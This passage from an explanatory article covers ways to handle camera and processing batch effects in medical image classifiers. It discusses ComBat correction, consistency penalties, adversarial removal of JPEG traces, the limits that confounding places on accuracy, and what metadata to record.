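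Correction is also unwise when there is no batch effect. *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization* (2026) notes that ComBat can then hide real effects and add spurious ones, and that its benefit to prediction models has been inconsistent. The paper's proposed method corrects the data only when it detects a large enough batch effect.

ComBat is also limited in a working classifier because the clinic does not know a new patient's diagnosis and so cannot include it in that person's correction. The clinic can apply values of γ and δ learned from the training photographs, but only for batches that appear in them, so the first patients photographed after the next update will have no correction. Developers should also estimate the correction without the test images, because using those images and their labels would leak information into the test.

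### Training a network to ignore the batch

Developers can instead alter the training images so that capture traces become unreliable. Cidon and colleagues gave a network two versions of each picture and penalised it when its outputs differed:

total loss = classification error + α × difference between the two outputs

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The team trained the network on Samsung photographs and measured instability between the Samsung and an iPhone. Ordinary training gave an instability of 7.2%. Adding the penalty and the matching iPhone photographs reduced it to 3.9%, or to 4.2% with only ten iPhone photographs per class. Without iPhone photographs, random changes to colour, brightness, contrast and compression gave 4.5%, compared with 6.6% for the corresponding ordinary training. Accuracy rose slightly. The experiment covered only two phones and a few kinds of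 object, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

Stojnić and colleagues tested random colour changes (colour jitter), blur and conversion to grey on ImageNet, in addition to the milder changes already in their training procedure. Blur alone made the network less sensitive to processing but had little effect on camera traces. The combination reduced both the sensitivity to processing and the camera traces.

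Their other remedy works on a finished encoder. It adds a linear layer, which replaces each number in the encoder's output with a weighted sum of all of them. The layer trains against a predictor that tries to identify the JPEG settings:

1. The team re-saves ImageNet pictures with different JPEG settings.
2. The predictor learns to identify the settings from the layer's output.
3. The predictor stays fixed while the layer learns to make it equally unsure of every setting. The layer must also keep its output close to the original and push apart pictures that share a setting.
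4. The predictor and the layer take turns for ten rounds.

*ImUnity* (2021) uses the same contest to hide the scanner in brain images, but trains the whole encoder instead of an added layer.

The table gives Stojnić and colleagues' results for a ResNet50 network. Interference is the difference in accuracy between tests where the capture traces help the network and tests where they mislead it, such as pos-same and neg-same.

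| Measure | Ordinary training | Altered images | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting identified (guessing: 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing identified (guessing: 33%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Manufacturer identified (guessing: 11%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Aperture identified (guessing: 6%) | 11.9% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Interference from JPEG settings | 2.7 points | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
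| Interference from resizing | 4.2 points | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Interference from camera type | 3.5 points | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Object recognition | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Using both remedies nearly eliminated interference from JPEG settings and more than halved interference from camera type, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points. The traces were still detectable, so a new classifier trained on confounded photographs could learn to use them.

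The linear layer was trained to remove only traces of JPEG settings, but it also weakened other traces. It reduced the probe's advantage over guessing by about 30% for JPEG settings, 24% for resizing and 35% for the manufacturer, but only 8% for aperture. This wider effect is useful because developers cannot anticipate every change to a camera, but it varies too much to rely on for any particular change.

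The layer had similar benefits for several published encoders, and their ordinary accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. It often helped with damaged photographs, artworks and sketches too, especially in the encoders most sensitive to capture traces, but it sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. Altering the training images raised ResNet50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Part of that gain probably comes from the model relying less on colour, which sketches usually lack, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the model would handle new cameras.

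Hiding the batch from a classifier can make it less accurate when batch and label are confounded. If the classifier's answers reveal nothing about the batch, it must call the same share of people positive in each. In the clinic's collection, 11% of people are positive before the update and 82% after it. The best such classifier would call 82% positive in both batches, including 318 healthy people photographed before the update. Its accuracy on the collection would be 68%, even if it could detect the disease perfectly. *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome* (2021) proves more generally that if a label reveals a great deal about the scanner, a network that is blind to the scanner cannot predict that label accurately.

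Developers can reduce the problem by hiding which batch a photograph came from separately for sick and healthy people. Each batch must then include both groups, which again depends on how the clinic collected its photographs. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) proves that no transformation of the images can fully align two batches with different shares of sick people. The clinic would still have to account for the disease rate separately, for instance when it sets the classifier's threshold.

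### Signals that the task needs

A remedy can remove evidence along with the shortcut. Converting the photographs to grey, for example, discards the hue altogether. In the skin clinic, typical red values were 0.51 for healthy skin and 0.60 for sick skin. If training randomly changes red by up to 10%, healthy skin ranges from 0.46 to 0.56 and sick skin from 0.54 to 0.66, so the ranges overlap. With changes of up to 2%, they stay apart. The clinic could use its colour chart to measure how much the cameras vary, and limit the random changes to that amount. The small loss of accuracy on ImageNet does not show how much accuracy the clinic would lose, since most everyday objects are recognisable without colour.

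Blur poses the same risk for conditions that show in fine texture. Fine pixel patterns may also be the main evidence that an image was generated. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained with strong links between JPEG settings and object labels were noticeably better at recognising generated pictures than an ordinary network, which averaged 57.3% where guessing would score 50%. Making an encoder less sensitive to processing could therefore make it worse at detecting generated images. For a detector, it is safer to equalise the compression and size of the training pictures, as Grommelt and colleagues did. This removes the link to the label without teaching the network to ignore fine detail.

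Developers should choose among remedies by testing them on images with realistic capture changes. Oala and colleagues ranked blood cell classifiers, each trained on the output of a different pipeline, by their average accuracy across all twelve pipelines and again by their accuracy on artificially damaged images. No classifier was in the top three of both rankings. A successful remedy will lower the score on the original test set if a shortcut tied to the clinic had inflated it, so developers should compare remedies on a balanced collection or on new batches.

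### What to record

Oala and colleagues published their raw images with a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset. Its questions cover what equipment and software collected the data, over what period, how the makers processed the data afterward and whether they kept the raw version. These are the right subjects, but a dataset's makers could answer some of the questions with "a digital camera, 2022 to 2024" and leave out a software update made during those years.

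To help identify batch effects, the record for each photograph should give the date, the individual device, its firmware version, the exposure and white balance settings, the lighting, and every later conversion or resizing. Authors should also publish a table of labels by batch. Readers could then calculate Cramér's V and see how much the confounding had reduced precision.

Corrections need the same care. Nygaard and colleagues looked at some of the 466 articles that cited ComBat and found that most described its use in a sentence or two. Many omitted what counted as a batch and whether the correction preserved differences between groups. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether the correction might have erased real differences or created false ones.

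The company that supplies a classifier could also state which changes in capture the classifier tolerates. Oala and colleagues suggest testing a classifier's sensitivity to each processing setting and giving the buyer the results. For their blood cell classifier, the supplier would warn against changing the black level or the noise reduction. Before installing a camera update, a hospital could then check the release notes against these results, provided the camera's maker disclosed what had changed.
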